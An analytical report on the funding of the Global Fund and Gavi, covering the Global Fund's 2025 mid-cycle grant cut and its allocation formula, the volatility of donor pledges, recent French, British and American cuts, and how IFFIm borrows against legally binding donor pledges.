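- The Secretariat expects the donor to announce the pledge formally within 90 days. Otherwise, the Fund adjusts for the risk in a later forecast.

The pledge must also be worth at least US$10 million. The 90% is the Secretariat's own estimate, and even if its estimates are accurate, about one in ten of these pledges will fail.

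A good deal of money was uncertain in this way. The Global Fund's accounts for 2025 listed about US$1.08 billion, 8.5% of the total, under "Other Public Donors" and gave no separate figures for France, Sweden or the European Commission. So far the Secretariat's forecasts have been reasonably accurate. In December 2025 the committee worked from an expected total of US$12.892 billion, and the figure given to the Board two months later was 2% lower. The sum for countries fell by 3%, from US$11.111 billion to US$10.783 billion.

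If an anticipated pledge fails, the Fund can take money back from countries. Every letter telling a country its allocation includes a deallocation clause, which protects the Fund by passing the risk of a missing pledge on to the country. The Secretariat says it would first work with its country teams on the timing of payments, then withhold some payments, and reduce allocations only as a last resort. It has until the end of March 2027 to do so, by which time many of the new grants should have started.

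### The cut of 2025

The Fund added this clause after it had to cut grants mid-cycle for the first time. In early 2025 it began to doubt that donors would pay the rest of their Seventh Replenishment pledges. It slowed new commitments in February, and in April it asked recipients to postpone lower-priority work.

By the end of June, donors had paid 78% of adjusted pledges, compared with 69% at the same point in the previous round, although the earlier figure seems to include pledges for COVID-19. Most donors had paid early to help the Fund. The worry was whether donors would pay the rest of their pledges. The Global Fund's *Approach to mid-cycle grant adaptations* (2025), a paper for the Board's May meeting, did not name the donors whose payments were in doubt, but the United States had by far the most left to pay, even allowing for its matching condition.

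The Secretariat considered four ways to share out a cut. Reducing every allocation by the same percentage would have ignored how much each country had already spent. Rerunning the original allocation formula with a smaller total would have hit many countries very hard. Cutting according to programme priorities would have meant relying on budgets that other donors' cuts had made out of date. The Secretariat recommended a fourth option, which was to cut only money that recipients had not yet spent. For each grant, the calculation was:

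*new budget = t − r × (u ÷ U)*

Here *t* is the grant's existing budget, *r* is the total the Fund wanted to recover, *u* is the amount the Fund expected the grant to have unspent on 30 June 2025, and *U* is the sum of *u* across all grants. The Fund set *r* at US$1.60 billion, and *U* was about US$10 billion, so each grant lost 16% of its unspent budget.

A recipient with a US$100 million grant that had spent US$75 million would lose 16% of the remaining US$25 million, or US$4 million. One that had spent US$20 million would lose US$12.8 million, and one that had spent nothing would lose US$16 million. The Secretariat called this "equitable but not equal", since countries with more unspent money also had more time to adjust. But slow starters lost the most, whatever the reason for their delay. Green (2025), in *Global Fund plans to cut $1.4 billion from grants it has already awarded*, reported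 cuts as high as 16% in some places, which is what the formula gives for a grant that had spent nothing.

Staff then reviewed the results country by country and restored US$166 million, taking into account conflict, critical gaps in services and the loss of other donors' money. The net cut of US$1.43 billion, or 11%, reduced grant budgets from US$13.33 billion to US$11.90 billion. The Secretariat took six and a half weeks to calculate and send out the new figures. Countries had until the end of September to revise more than 200 grants.

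A signed grant agreement gave recipients little protection from the cut. At current exchange rates, the cut came to US$1.47 billion. The interim accounts show that US$1.3 billion of this came from grants that the Fund had signed but not committed. Only US$4 million came from money it already owed to recipients.

### What the Inspector General examined

The Fund's Inspector General, whose office is independent of the Secretariat, reviewed the cut while it was under way. The Global Fund's *Rapid Assurance Review* (2025) found "no material issues". It concluded that the Secretariat had made reasonable assumptions, applied the formula consistently, and given the Board's committees enough information about the results.

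But the Inspector General did not assess whether the formula was good, because the Secretariat had already discussed it with the Board. The review also left out how the Fund communicated the cuts to countries and how it reduced its central programmes. It ended before countries revised their grants, so the Inspector General could not determine how the cuts affected patients. The Inspector General says this kind of review gives less assurance than a normal audit.

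The formula also relied on a forecast of how much each grant would have spent by 30 June, because recipients would not report their actual spending until later in the year. The Secretariat did not know the full extent of cuts by other donors either, so the Inspector General warned that some grants might need further changes. The review suggested that if the Fund ever had to repeat the exercise, it could gain flexibility by cutting more at the start and keeping the extra as a buffer to return to countries later.

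### Evidence of harm

Countries protected treatment and prevention better than other work. In the Fund's comparison of budgets before and after the cut, spending on treatment fell by 5% and on prevention by 4%, while spending on health systems fell by 11% and on programme management by 7%. These percentages cover only about US$0.7 billion of the cut. The Fund attributes the other US$0.7 billion to unsigned grants, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with its interim accounts.

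The Global Fund's *2023-2028 Strategic Performance Report Executive Summary* (2026) adds that countries protected their budgets for drugs and other health products. Human rights programmes lost money, though central funding shielded some of them. Tighter budgets also reduced investment in monitoring and data systems, and disruption to donor funding delayed or cancelled major health surveys.

As a result, it's harder to measure any harm to patients. The performance report's figures for deaths and infections stop in 2024, before the cut. Even with later data, it would be hard to separate the effects of the Fund's cut from those of the loss of American bilateral aid, which the Global Fund says had been disrupting the same programmes since February 2025.

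The Fund's annual report says that the process went "remarkably smoothly" and that most countries protected the most critical services. Fionnuala Murphy of the advocacy group Frontline AIDS praised the Fund's emphasis on involving communities, but told Green that community organisations would be very worried wherever information was slow to reach them. Both accounts could be true, since a national committee can agree on a sensible list of cuts before a small local group learns it is on it. The evidence shows that countries lost planned services and support, but it does not show how many people became ill or died as a result.

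### Cutting early or waiting

The main defence of the cut is that a later one would have taken a larger share of the remaining budget, because recipients keep spending while the shortfall stays the same. By the end of December 2025, recipients had spent US$5.1 billion. Without the cut, about US$8.2 billion of the original US$13.33 billion would have been left, and recovering US$1.60 billion would have taken 19% of it instead of 16%. The share would probably have been even higher if the Fund had not deliberately slowed spending during the year.

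Most of the US$5.4 billion in cash that the Fund held at the end of June 2025 already had a use, although it was more than the Fund disbursed in grants in the whole of that year. After the cut, the Fund owed US$2.9 billion on grants and had approved or signed for another US$6.0 billion that it had not yet committed. Its cash and signed donor agreements together came to US$7.3 billion, so it was relying on unsigned pledges and other future income for about US$1.6 billion, before operating costs. Without the cut, that gap would have been about US$3 billion.

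The Secretariat also ran a stress test that compared the next 12 months of payments with the cash it already had, and worked out which payments it would make first if money ran short.

Events have mostly supported the decision so far. In September 2025, the Fund still considered US$1.7 billion in pledges uncertain. It could exclude all of that money from its forecast and still show a surplus of US$113 million, but without the cut it would have been about US$1.3 billion short. Investment income of US$762 million over the cycle also helped. About US$2 billion in pledges was still unpaid in March 2026. If the United States eventually pays most of what it owes, the Fund will have cut more than it needed to, and late money can't fully make up for services that countries have already dropped.

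### From the Fund's account to spending

Over the three years of the Seventh Replenishment, the Fund disbursed more in grants than it received from donors.

| Year | Cash received from donors (US$ billion) | Grants disbursed (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.613 | 5.121 |
| 2024 | 4.860 | 4.931 |
| 2025 | 4.088 | 3.962 |
| Total | 13.561 | 14.014 |

These totals cover every grant cycle and the Fund's COVID-19 programme, so they don't show whether Seventh Replenishment money was enough for the grants it was meant to fund. The Fund paid the US$453 million difference and more than US$1.1 billion in operating costs mainly from its investments. It took in more than it disbursed only in 2025, the year of the cut.

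Recipients can hold money after the Fund disburses it. By the end of 2025, the Fund had disbursed US$6.7 billion for the current cycle's grants, and recipients had reported spending US$5.1 billion. That was 81% of the US$6.3 billion budgeted to that date, compared with an absorption rate of 77% at the same point in the previous cycle.

Absorption had been only 69% in June 2025, but the improvement may be partly due to the cut. The June figure is a share of the original budgets, and the same spending is a larger share of a smaller budget. Recipients also normally spend slowly at first. Those in the 2020–2022 cycle eventually spent 92% of their budgets. In the current cycle, recipients had spent 76% of their budgets for buying health products by June 2025, but only 45% of those for strengthening health systems.

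At the end of 2025, recipients had spent US$1.2 billion less than they had budgeted to spend by then, and donors were about US$2 billion behind their adjusted pledges. Recipients could still spend much of the US$1.2 billion in the final year of their grants, so their underspending doesn't show that countries didn't need the money donors hadn't paid. The Fund can respond to slow spending by giving a recipient more time or moving money to another programme. If a donor doesn't pay, the Fund has to find the money elsewhere or cut what it has promised.

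Slow spending can delay the cash shortage caused by a missing pledge, and overallocation relies on some money never being spent. The Fund has less of this slack than it used to. By mid-2026 it expected to use 99% of its available resources, above its target range of 95% to 98%, and it warned that this left little room to absorb another shock.

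## How much funding changes from one cycle to the next

A fund whose donors all pay in full can still run short of money if the next round of pledges is much smaller. Donors announced US$15.85 billion for the Global Fund's Seventh Replenishment and US$12.64 billion for its Eighth, a fall of about a fifth.

### Volatility and unpredictability

Volatility is how much funding moves over time. Unpredictability is how far it departs from what donors promised. A simple measure of each is:

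*volatility = average of |xₜ − xₜ₋₁| ÷ xₜ₋₁*

*unpredictability = average of |pₜ − aₜ| ÷ pₜ*

Here *x* is the funding for cycle *t*, *p* is what donors promised for that cycle and *a* is what they paid. The vertical bars mean that rises and falls both count as positive.

Suppose donors promise a fund US$100 million, then US$60 million, then US$100 million, and pay in full each time. Funding falls by 40% and then rises by 67%, so volatility is 53%, but unpredictability is zero. The fund will struggle in the middle cycle, but it can prepare. Now suppose donors promise another fund US$100 million every cycle and always pay US$80 million. Its volatility is zero and its unpredictability is 20%. Its managers would soon learn to plan on US$80 million, which is roughly what the Global Fund does when it adjusts pledges.

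The Global Fund's funding used to be fairly predictable. Welch and Laub (2025) calculate in *From pledges to impact* that 8.5% of all pledges across its replenishments have not reached it as cash, a figure that includes set-asides donors spent themselves. By the end of March 2026, donors had still not paid 25% of what they announced for the Seventh Replenishment.

### Twenty years of pledges

The table applies the volatility measure to both funds. Each announced total is divided by the number of years it covers, because the Global Fund's first round lasted only two years. The last two columns give the amounts in 2025 prices, converted using the US consumer price index for the year of each pledging event.

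| Round | US$ billion per year | Change | US$ billion per year, 2025 prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, 2005 | 1.85 | – | 3.05 | – |
| Global Fund, 2007 | 3.23 | +75% | 5.02 | +65% |
| Global Fund, 2010 | 3.90 | +21% | 5.76 | +15% |
| Global Fund, 2013 | 4.00 | +3% | 5.53 | −4% |
| Global Fund, 2016 | 4.30 | +8% | 5.77 | +4% |
| Global Fund, 2019 | 4.67 | +9% | 5.88 | +2% |
| Global Fund, 2022 | 5.28 | +13% | 5.81 | −1% |
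| Global Fund, 2025 | 4.21 | −20% | 4.21 | −28% |
| Gavi, 2011 | 0.86 | – | 1.23 | – |
| Gavi, 2015 | 1.50 | +74% | 2.04 | +66% |
| Gavi, 2020 | 1.76 | +17% | 2.19 | +7% |
| Gavi, 2025 | 1.80 | +2% | 1.80 | −18% |

The Global Fund's volatility is 21% in nominal terms and 17% after inflation. Gavi's is 31% and 30%, but those figures average only three changes. Early growth accounts for much of the volatility in both. Without the first change in each series, the Global Fund's volatility drops to 12% in nominal terms and 9% after inflation, and Gavi's drops to 10% and 13%.

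The Global Fund's pledges rose steadily between 2010 and 2022, but barely changed after inflation. In the 2025 round, the yearly amount fell below its 2007 level. A planner looking at the record in 2022 would have seen fifteen years without a serious fall, and might reasonably have expected another round without one.

Gavi's 2% rise is misleading because its latest total contains so much older money. Only about US$5.8 billion is new, 34% less than the US$8.8 billion announced in 2020. Earlier totals may also have included some older commitments, so the true fall is probably smaller. US consumer prices are also an imperfect guide to Gavi's costs. For example, *Mind the Gap*, the Center for Global Development's account of Gavi's Brussels summit, reports that the makers of one malaria vaccine have promised to halve its price to below US$5 a dose by 2028.

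The size of the Global Fund's latest fall also depends on the baseline. The amount governments announced fell by 20%, but the Global Fund reports a 14% fall from its adjusted figures for the Seventh Replenishment. Excluding the US$1.07 billion of American matching money that other donors did not give enough to release produces almost the same result. The 14% figure is closer to the change in how much money the Fund could plan with.

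These changes reach countries through their allocations, which have not changed in proportion to pledges. Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations* reports allocations of US$12.7 billion for the 2020–2022 cycle, US$13.1 billion for the next and US$10.78 billion for the latest. Allocations rose by only 3% when pledges rose by 13%, then fell by 18% when pledges fell by 20%. The latest fall is about 8% when measured against what remained after the mid-cycle cut of 2025, because that cut had already made more than half of the reduction.

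These figures leave out COVID-19 money. Welch and Laub note that leftover funds from the Global Fund's pandemic programme brought its total investment for 2023–2025 to about US$18 billion. The Eighth Replenishment's target of US$18 billion would only have kept support at that level.

### A few large donors

The seven largest donors provided an average of 82% of the Global Fund's money over its last three replenishments, according to Welch and Laub. Jerving (2025) reported in *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* that the United States alone accounts for 33% of the Global Fund's total funding. Similarly, the Center for Global Development found that the United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and the Gates Foundation had supplied 65% of Gavi's funding since 2000.

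A donor's effect on the total is its share of the total multiplied by the percentage change in its pledge. The United States made up 38% of the Seventh Replenishment's announced total and cut its pledge by 23%, which reduced the total by about 9%. If Germany had pledged nothing, the total would have fallen by about the same amount. At November 2025 exchange rates, the reductions by the United States, France and Japan come to about US$3 billion, nearly all of the US$3.2 billion fall.

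Having more donors would make funding steadier only if they didn't all cut at once. If seven equal donors each changed their pledges by about 30% from round to round, independently of one another, the total would typically change by only about 11% (30% divided by the square root of seven), because some increases would offset some cuts. If they all moved in the same direction, the total would change by about 30%. Donors mostly did move together in 2025, when, Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026) reports, nine of the ten leading donors reduced their pledges to the Global Fund and only Norway gave more.

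### The French, British and American cuts

France had been one of the Global Fund's most dependable supporters. It raised its pledge by 20% in 2019 and by 23% in 2022, to €1.596 billion. For 2026 to 2028 it pledged €660 million, a cut of just under 59% (most reports give 58%).

The French foreign ministry told Health Policy Watch that the government had to cap its deficit at 5% of GDP in 2026. France's aid budget was falling by €800 million that year, to 38% below its 2024 level, according to allAfrica's *France Cuts Funding for Global Fund to Fight Aids, TB and Malaria*. The campaign group ONE (2026) traces the retreat to 2024, when France cut its aid budget sharply and abolished the "solidarity taxes" that had helped to pay for aid. On 3 February 2026 the National Assembly unanimously called for stronger support for the global fight against HIV, but the government confirmed the cut later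 that month.

The French cut is now firm. In a written answer of 25 August 2026, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Baisse du financement français au Fonds mondial de lutte contre les maladies*, the government repeated the figure of €660 million. This includes €60 million for L'Initiative, France's own technical assistance programme, so at most €600 million will reach the Fund. The government said it had scheduled the authority to commit the whole amount in 2026 and planned to pay more than 60% by the end of 2027, though it described the contribution agreement as still to come. By 11 November, France had paid €74 million, according to the Global Fund's *France* page. France's funding has been volatile but, so far, fairly predictable, which shows that a donor can make a very large cut and still offer a clear payment schedule.

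The United Kingdom cut its pledge to the Global Fund by 15%, from £1 billion to £850 million. It announced the new amount before the Johannesburg summit, and the Fund still listed it in February 2026. Three years earlier, the United Kingdom and Italy had not yet pledged when the New York conference ended with US$14.2 billion, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Sida, tuberculose et paludisme*. The smaller pledge arguably still shows that the Fund is a priority, because Welch and Laub expected total British aid to fall much further, by 38% in real terms between 2023 and 2026. The Fund will receive somewhat less than £850 million because the United Kingdom is again keeping part of its pledge for technical assistance.

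The American pledge is the least settled. It fell from US$6 billion to US$4.6 billion, a cut of 23%. But the advocacy group Friends of the Global Fight (2026) points out that other donors had unlocked only about US$4.9 billion of the earlier offer. The cut from that amount is 7%.

Jerving reported that the United States had kept its matching ratio for the new round, at US$1 for every US$2 from other donors. Other donors would have to give US$9.2 billion to unlock the full US$4.6 billion. They have announced about US$8.04 billion, which would unlock US$4.02 billion, a shortfall of about US$580 million. The Fund's deductions from the Eighth Replenishment total US$588 million and are mostly set-asides, so they cannot also include that shortfall. The Secretariat presumably expects more pledges or a looser reading of the rule. If neither happens, the American contribution will be 18% below what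 the previous offer unlocked.

Congress has so far approved 27% of the new pledge. It appropriated US$1.25 billion for the 2026 financial year, down from US$1.65 billion the year before, and lawmakers described this as the first instalment, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security Department of State*. Friends of the Global Fight asked Congress for US$1.533 billion for 2027, a third of the pledge. If Congress approved that amount, it would still have to appropriate US$1.82 billion for 2028 to fulfil the pledge.

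Congress also directed the State Department to pay what it still owed from the previous round. RESULTS, another advocacy group, interprets this in *Congress moves towards final foreign aid funding levels in FY26* as a way to stop the administration from counting old money towards the new pledge. An appropriation doesn't guarantee payment. The Trump administration withheld money that Congress had approved for Gavi.

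### Elections, budgets and exchange rates

The Global Fund says elections and changes of government delayed several negotiations in 2025, as new administrations reviewed what their predecessors had intended to give. A replenishment every three years will almost always coincide with an election in at least one large donor country.

Budget rules can limit a donor even when its politics are stable. The European Commission offered the Global Fund €700 million, but only €185 million was immediately available under its current long-term budget, according to its *Commission announces new global health commitments* (2026). Much of the rest will depend on a budget that starts in 2028. Health Policy Watch reported that the Commission planned to spread the €700 million over four years, which would make its yearly contribution about 27% lower than in the previous round.

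Exchange rates can make an unchanged pledge look like an increase. Norway's pledge, the one exception Human Rights Watch identified, rose from US$193.2 million to US$195.7 million, but it was 2 billion kroner both times.

Competition between funds is harder to measure. Gavi and the Global Fund held their summits five months apart in 2025, and a committee of the Global Fund's Board named donor fatigue and overlapping replenishments as risks. On their present schedules, 2040 is the next year in which both funds will hold summits. But other international funds ask the same governments for money, so replenishments overlap more often than that.

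It's unclear how much more the Global Fund would have raised if Gavi hadn't also been raising money in 2025. Welch and Laub expected the aid budgets of the Fund's six largest public donors to shrink by an average of 38% between 2023 and 2026. A cut of that size could explain the poor result even without competition from Gavi.

### The cancelled Round 11

The Global Fund's worst funding crisis before 2025 came while pledges were rising. Donors announced US$11.7 billion at the Third Replenishment in 2010, a fifth more than at the previous replenishment. A year later, the Fund cancelled a round of new grants.

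At the time, countries applied to the Fund in periodic rounds for as much as they thought they needed, rather than receiving allocations. The Board approved proposals that passed a technical review if the Fund had the money. The Fund opened Round 11 in August 2011. The Board cancelled it at a meeting in Accra that November, while countries were still preparing their applications.

The Fund had lowered its income forecast for several reasons. European governments were dealing with a debt crisis, and some donors were paying late or less than expected. Germany, Sweden and others had also suspended payments early in the year because of press reports of fraud in some grants.

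The Board replaced Round 11 with the Transitional Funding Mechanism, which offered up to two years of money to keep essential services going where existing grants would run out before early 2014. Countries couldn't use it to expand services. A country that had planned to put more patients on HIV treatment with Round 11 money had to wait, find the money elsewhere or drop the plan.

In May 2012, six months after the cancellation, the Fund announced that it expected to have US$1.6 billion more for 2012 to 2014 than it had forecast. The increase came partly from its own savings and partly from donors who had regained confidence. With hindsight the Board had been too cautious, though it couldn't have known that donors would return so soon. The Fund later replaced rounds with the allocation system it uses now.

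Announced pledges grew at a healthy rate during this period. The damage came from the gap between the funding forecast and the money received, so a fund needs to track both volatility and unpredictability.

### Gavi's smaller budget

In July 2025, before its new five-year period began, Gavi's Board cut planned spending by 16%, from US$11.9 billion to US$10 billion. Countries had not yet started programmes with this money, so Gavi avoided the disruption of taking back grants, which the Global Fund was doing that same summer.

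The US$10 billion plan is still larger than the US$8.8 billion donors announced for the previous period, but about 9% smaller after inflation. Most of the cut was to planned growth, which mattered because Gavi had intended to bring more vaccines, including the one against malaria, to many more children.

The Gavi Board paper of July 2026 gives the new total but doesn't list what Gavi dropped to reach it. Just after the summit, the Center for Global Development suggested that savings could come from lower vaccine prices, though these might take time, and from cutting grants for health systems, support for middle-income countries and the Secretariat. The Secretariat had already committed to cutting its costs by 30% by 2026. The Center urged Gavi to protect childhood vaccination in the poorest countries above everything else. These were proposals to the Board, so they don't show which programmes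 lost money.

Three of Gavi's four largest historical donors reduced or ended their support. The United States withdrew under the Trump administration, and the United Kingdom cut its pledge from £1.6 billion to £1.25 billion. Norway cut its pledge from 10 billion kroner to 8 billion, but 3 billion of the new pledge was money it already owed to Gavi's borrowing facility. Norway's new money may therefore have fallen by as much as half.

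### What economists have found about volatile aid

Economists have mostly studied aid to whole countries, measured year by year. *Aid Volatility* (2003), by Aleš Bulíř and Javier Hamann of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared aid with governments' tax revenue in 72 countries between 1975 and 1997. They removed the long-term trend from each series and measured how much the remainder varied. Aid was more volatile than tax revenue, especially in countries that depended heavily on aid. It also tended to rise slightly in good years and fall in bad ones, so it did little to cushion a recession. Donors' commitments were almost useless for predicting how much donors would pay. Bulíř and Hamann repeated the analysis in 2008 with newer data and found no improvement.

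In *Predictability of Aid* (2008), Oya Celasun and Jan Walliser found that yearly aid to sub-Saharan African countries differed from donors' commitments by an average of about 3.4% of GDP between 1990 and 2005. Using IMF programme records, they also found that governments cut investment and borrowed more when aid fell short. When more aid arrived than expected, governments spent more on day-to-day costs or repaid debt instead of restoring the investment. A shortfall followed by an equal windfall therefore left a country with fewer roads and clinics than steady aid would have paid for.

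Homi Kharas's *Measuring the Cost of Aid Volatility* (2008) estimates how much aid a country would give up to receive the rest smoothly. It uses a model from finance in which an investor will accept a lower average return if it is steadier. The estimate was 15% to 20% of the aid's value, or about US$16 billion a year at the time. The loss ranged from 7 to 28 cents per dollar, depending on the donor. These figures rely heavily on the assumption that recipient countries value stability in the way investors do.

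None of these results applies directly to Gavi or the Global Fund, because each fund pools many donors and holds reserves, which protects countries from some of the yearly variation. Donors' payments to the Global Fund can vary widely from year to year, as Welch and Laub show for Australia, without changing a country's grant. The pool can't absorb a fall in most donors' pledges at once. Celasun and Walliser's finding does fit what happened in 2025, when countries facing the mid-cycle cut protected treatment and cut health systems more, the closest thing in a grant to investment.

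A common objection to this research is that aid ought to change when circumstances do. Donors were surely right to give the Global Fund much more during the COVID-19 pandemic, though this raised the measured volatility of its funding. Suspending payments after reports of fraud can also be reasonable. *Aid, Volatility, and Growth Again* (2009), by Lisa Chauvet and Patrick Guillaumont, argues that volatile aid can make a country's economy more stable if it rises when export earnings fall, so how much aid varies does not by itself show whether the variation is harmful.

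The objection is a good reason not to aim for zero volatility, but it doesn't explain the 2025 fall very well. France cited its deficit as the reason, and the Global Fund says that the key donors who could not pledge at the summit had reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. The Fund has an interest in saying so, but France also praised the Fund and said it remained fully committed. Need had not fallen either, since cuts in bilateral aid were already disrupting health services in the same countries.

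### New donors and private money

Private donors pledged at least US$1.34 billion to the Global Fund's Eighth Replenishment, a record for the Fund. The Gates Foundation promised US$912 million of this, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a British charity, promised US$135 million. But private donors had signed agreements worth US$1.22 billion for the Seventh, so the increase was only about US$120 million, while the total fell by US$3.2 billion. These figures support Vincent Leclercq, who runs the AIDS network Coalition Plus and called the idea that foundations could make up for such cuts "an illusion".

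Private money is also less flexible. Restrictions kept about US$428 million of it, nearly a third, out of the general pool for countries. Donors had set aside US$306 million for catalytic investments, according to allAfrica's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion*. Money for new diagnostics or regional manufacturing may be useful, but a health ministry can't use it to replace lost funding for HIV drugs. The new Malaria Impact Accelerator will bring in more restricted money.

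Private donors help between rounds. They provided 84% of the US$185 million in extra pledges that the Global Fund raised for the Seventh Replenishment after its launch. A foundation doesn't need a parliament's approval to add money halfway through a cycle. It can also keep its funding steady when governments cut theirs, as the Gates Foundation did in 2025 by pledging US$1.6 billion to Gavi again. But prices had risen by about 24% since its previous pledge, so the same sum was worth about a fifth less.

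Contributions from new government donors are still too small to change the totals much. Gavi gained seven core donors, including Indonesia, Greece and Singapore. African governments pledged US$51.6 million to the Global Fund, and South Africa more than doubled its contribution. That is a serious commitment from countries that also receive grants, but together the African pledges would replace only about 5% of the amount France cut from its pledge.

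## Longer promises that bind donors in law

Donors to Gavi and the Global Fund choose a new amount at the start of each round, and in 2025 most of the large donors reduced theirs. A commitment that lasted through several rounds would leave them less freedom to do this. Eleven governments have made such commitments to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which borrows against them to pay for Gavi's vaccines.

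### Contracts, notes and appropriations

A multi-year contribution agreement is a contract between a donor and a fund, so the fund could take a donor to court for not paying. In September 2010 the Global Fund's Board made these agreements the main way for donors to contribute, preferably without conditions. Three months later, in a decision on the Global Fund's *Comprehensive Funding Policy* (2010), the Board began counting the unconditional parts as assets. A donor can withhold payment if a condition it wrote into the agreement isn't met. A common condition makes each payment depend on parliament approving that year's budget.

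A promissory note is a donor's written promise to pay a fixed sum on a set date or whenever the holder asks. Donors to the World Bank's IDA often pay with notes, which IDA cashes over several years. The holder can demand payment without proving that it has met the terms of a grant, so the donor has fewer grounds for refusing to pay. The donor government still has to find the cash in its budget when the holder demands payment.

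A parliament can also approve money before the year the government will spend it. This gives the government authority in domestic law but doesn't give the fund a contract. A later parliament can cancel the money, and a government may decline to spend it. In September 2025 the US Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold about US$4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had appropriated, finding that the aid groups who sued probably had no right to enforce the spending. French budget law separates the authority to commit several years of spending from the authority to pay out each year's cash, so France can commit its whole Global Fund pledge in 2026 and still need a yearly vote to pay it.

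Even with a strong contract, a fund would hesitate to sue a government that it will soon ask for more money. The practical penalty is damage to the donor's reputation, which is probably worse for breaking a contract than for breaking a pledge made at a summit.

### How IFFIm turns promises into cash

The United Kingdom proposed IFFIm in 2003, and it sold its first bonds in 2006. It is a British charity with no employees. Gavi handles its administration and the World Bank manages its money. IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* describes how the money moves:

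1. A donor signs a legally binding agreement to pay Gavi fixed amounts on fixed dates, for up to 20 years.
2. Gavi transfers the right to those payments to IFFIm.
3. IFFIm sells bonds to investors and gives Gavi money from the proceeds.
4. IFFIm repays the bonds as the donors pay, and sells new bonds if the old ones fall due first.

The table gives each donor's commitments in dollars at the exchange rates of 31 December 2025. It leaves out promises from Gavi's 2025 round, which IFFIm had not yet recorded.

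| Donor | First agreement | Longest payment period | Total committed (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2006 | 20 years | 3,486 |
| France | 2006 | 19 years | 1,633 |
| Norway | 2006 | 10 years | 932 |
| Italy | 2006 | 20 years | 768 |
| Netherlands | 2009 | 10 years | 454 |
| Spain | 2006 | 20 years | 428 |
| Sweden | 2006 | 15 years | 302 |
| Australia | 2011 | 19 years | 250 |
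| Canada | 2023 | 7 years | 91 |
| Brazil | 2018 | 20 years | 20 |
| South Africa | 2007 | 20 years | 20 |
| Total | | | 8,385 |

Some donors have committed themselves for longer than 20 years by signing more than one agreement. The United Kingdom signed its first in 2006 and its fourth in June 2022. Payments under the fourth run from October 2026 to October 2029.

IFFIm has raised more than US$11 billion in 45 bond sales, according to Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026). Some of that money only repaid earlier bonds. By the end of 2025, Gavi had received US$6.6 billion from IFFIm, about 17% of its funding. This included US$316 million for research by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which develops vaccines against epidemic diseases.

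Donors had paid IFFIm US$6.0 billion by the same date, so after 19 years Gavi had received only about US$0.6 billion more than that. Over 2024 and 2025, IFFIm gave Gavi US$806 million and collected US$1,037 million from donors, so it was no longer advancing money on balance. IFFIm's newsletter (2026) describes a shift from front-loading (borrowing against future payments to spend the money now) towards giving Gavi flexibility over when it draws money.

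### The clause that reduces payments

IFFIm calls its donors' pledges irrevocable, but one clause lets donors pay less if certain countries fall into protracted arrears to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Each of 71 lower-income countries has a fixed weight of between 0.5% and 5%, and the weights add up to 100%. If one of these countries falls into protracted arrears, donors can reduce each payment by that country's weight until it clears them.

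Nigeria's weight is 5%, so if it fell into protracted arrears, a donor that owed IFFIm US$10 million that year could pay US$9.5 million. If all seven countries with a 5% weight were in protracted arrears at once, the payment would fall to US$6.5 million.

The clause has mattered less than IFFIm first expected. In 2006 IFFIm valued donors' pledges at 17.6% below their full amount to allow for these reductions, but by the end of 2025 it had lowered the allowance to 4.6%. No country on the list has been in protracted arrears since May 2021, when Sudan, whose weight is 0.5%, cleared its debt.

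### The payment record

No donor appears to have defaulted on IFFIm. IFFIm reports occasional late payments, which it calls administrative and immaterial. Fitch Ratings' *International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* (2026) reports that most delays lasted only days, but that one 2019 payment, from a country it doesn't name, arrived several months late.

A donor that refused to pay would be in material breach of its agreement. Fitch notes that this would not count as a default on the country's own bonds, so a government could stop paying IFFIm without facing the full consequences of defaulting on its ordinary lenders. No donor has to cover another's missed payments. In Spain, the Council of Ministers has to approve the payment every year, even though the obligation lasts 20 years.

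Italy offers a rough test of whether donors are more likely to pay when a promise is legally binding. It did not pay the Global Fund what it had pledged for 2009 and 2010, as its public finances worsened, but it has since paid all of its 2006 obligation to IFFIm, which covered the same years. One country is not enough to show that the law made the difference, and governments that sign 20-year contracts may be unusually reliable anyway. Still, IFFIm's donors have kept paying through a financial crisis, a pandemic and several rounds of aid cuts, which is a better record than that of donors to the Global Fund's Seventh Replenishment.

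### Ratings and borrowing costs

Moody's rates IFFIm Aa1, S&P rates it AA and Fitch rates it AA−, which are one, two and three steps below the highest rating. These ratings depend on the donors' credit, because donor payments are IFFIm's only large source of income. Fitch changed its outlook on IFFIm to negative in late 2025, after doing the same for France. By June 2026 the outlook was stable again, and Fitch was basing IFFIm's rating on the United Kingdom's.

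IFFIm also limits its borrowing to protect investors. At the end of 2025 its rules allowed net debt of up to 76.2% of the present value of donors' pledges, and it had used 60.3%. It must hold enough cash and investments to cover a year of debt payments. It needed US$1.1 billion to meet that requirement and held US$1.5 billion.

On average, IFFIm has borrowed at 0.36 percentage points above a standard US overnight interest rate, while its donors would have paid 0.26 points above that rate. Sceptics therefore argue that governments should borrow the money themselves and give it to Gavi straight away, as GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* (2026) reports. The difference is only about US$1 million a year for each US$1 billion borrowed, and Brazil and South Africa pay more to borrow than IFFIm does. The sceptics are probably right that direct borrowing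 would be cheaper for most of the large donors, but a finance ministry that had to borrow the whole sum this year might give much less.

### What US$10 million a year is worth today

Suppose a donor signs an obligation to pay US$10 million at the end of each year for 20 years. The most that a lender would advance today is the present value of those payments:

*P = A × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] ÷ r*

Here *A* is the yearly payment, *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years. IFFIm sold its latest bond in April 2026 at 4%, midway between the two rates in the table.

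| US$ million | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Total the donor pays over 20 years | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Most that a borrower could raise today | 148.8 | 124.6 |
| Interest | 51.2 | 75.4 |
| Raised today if debt is limited to 76.2% of present value | 113.4 | 95.0 |

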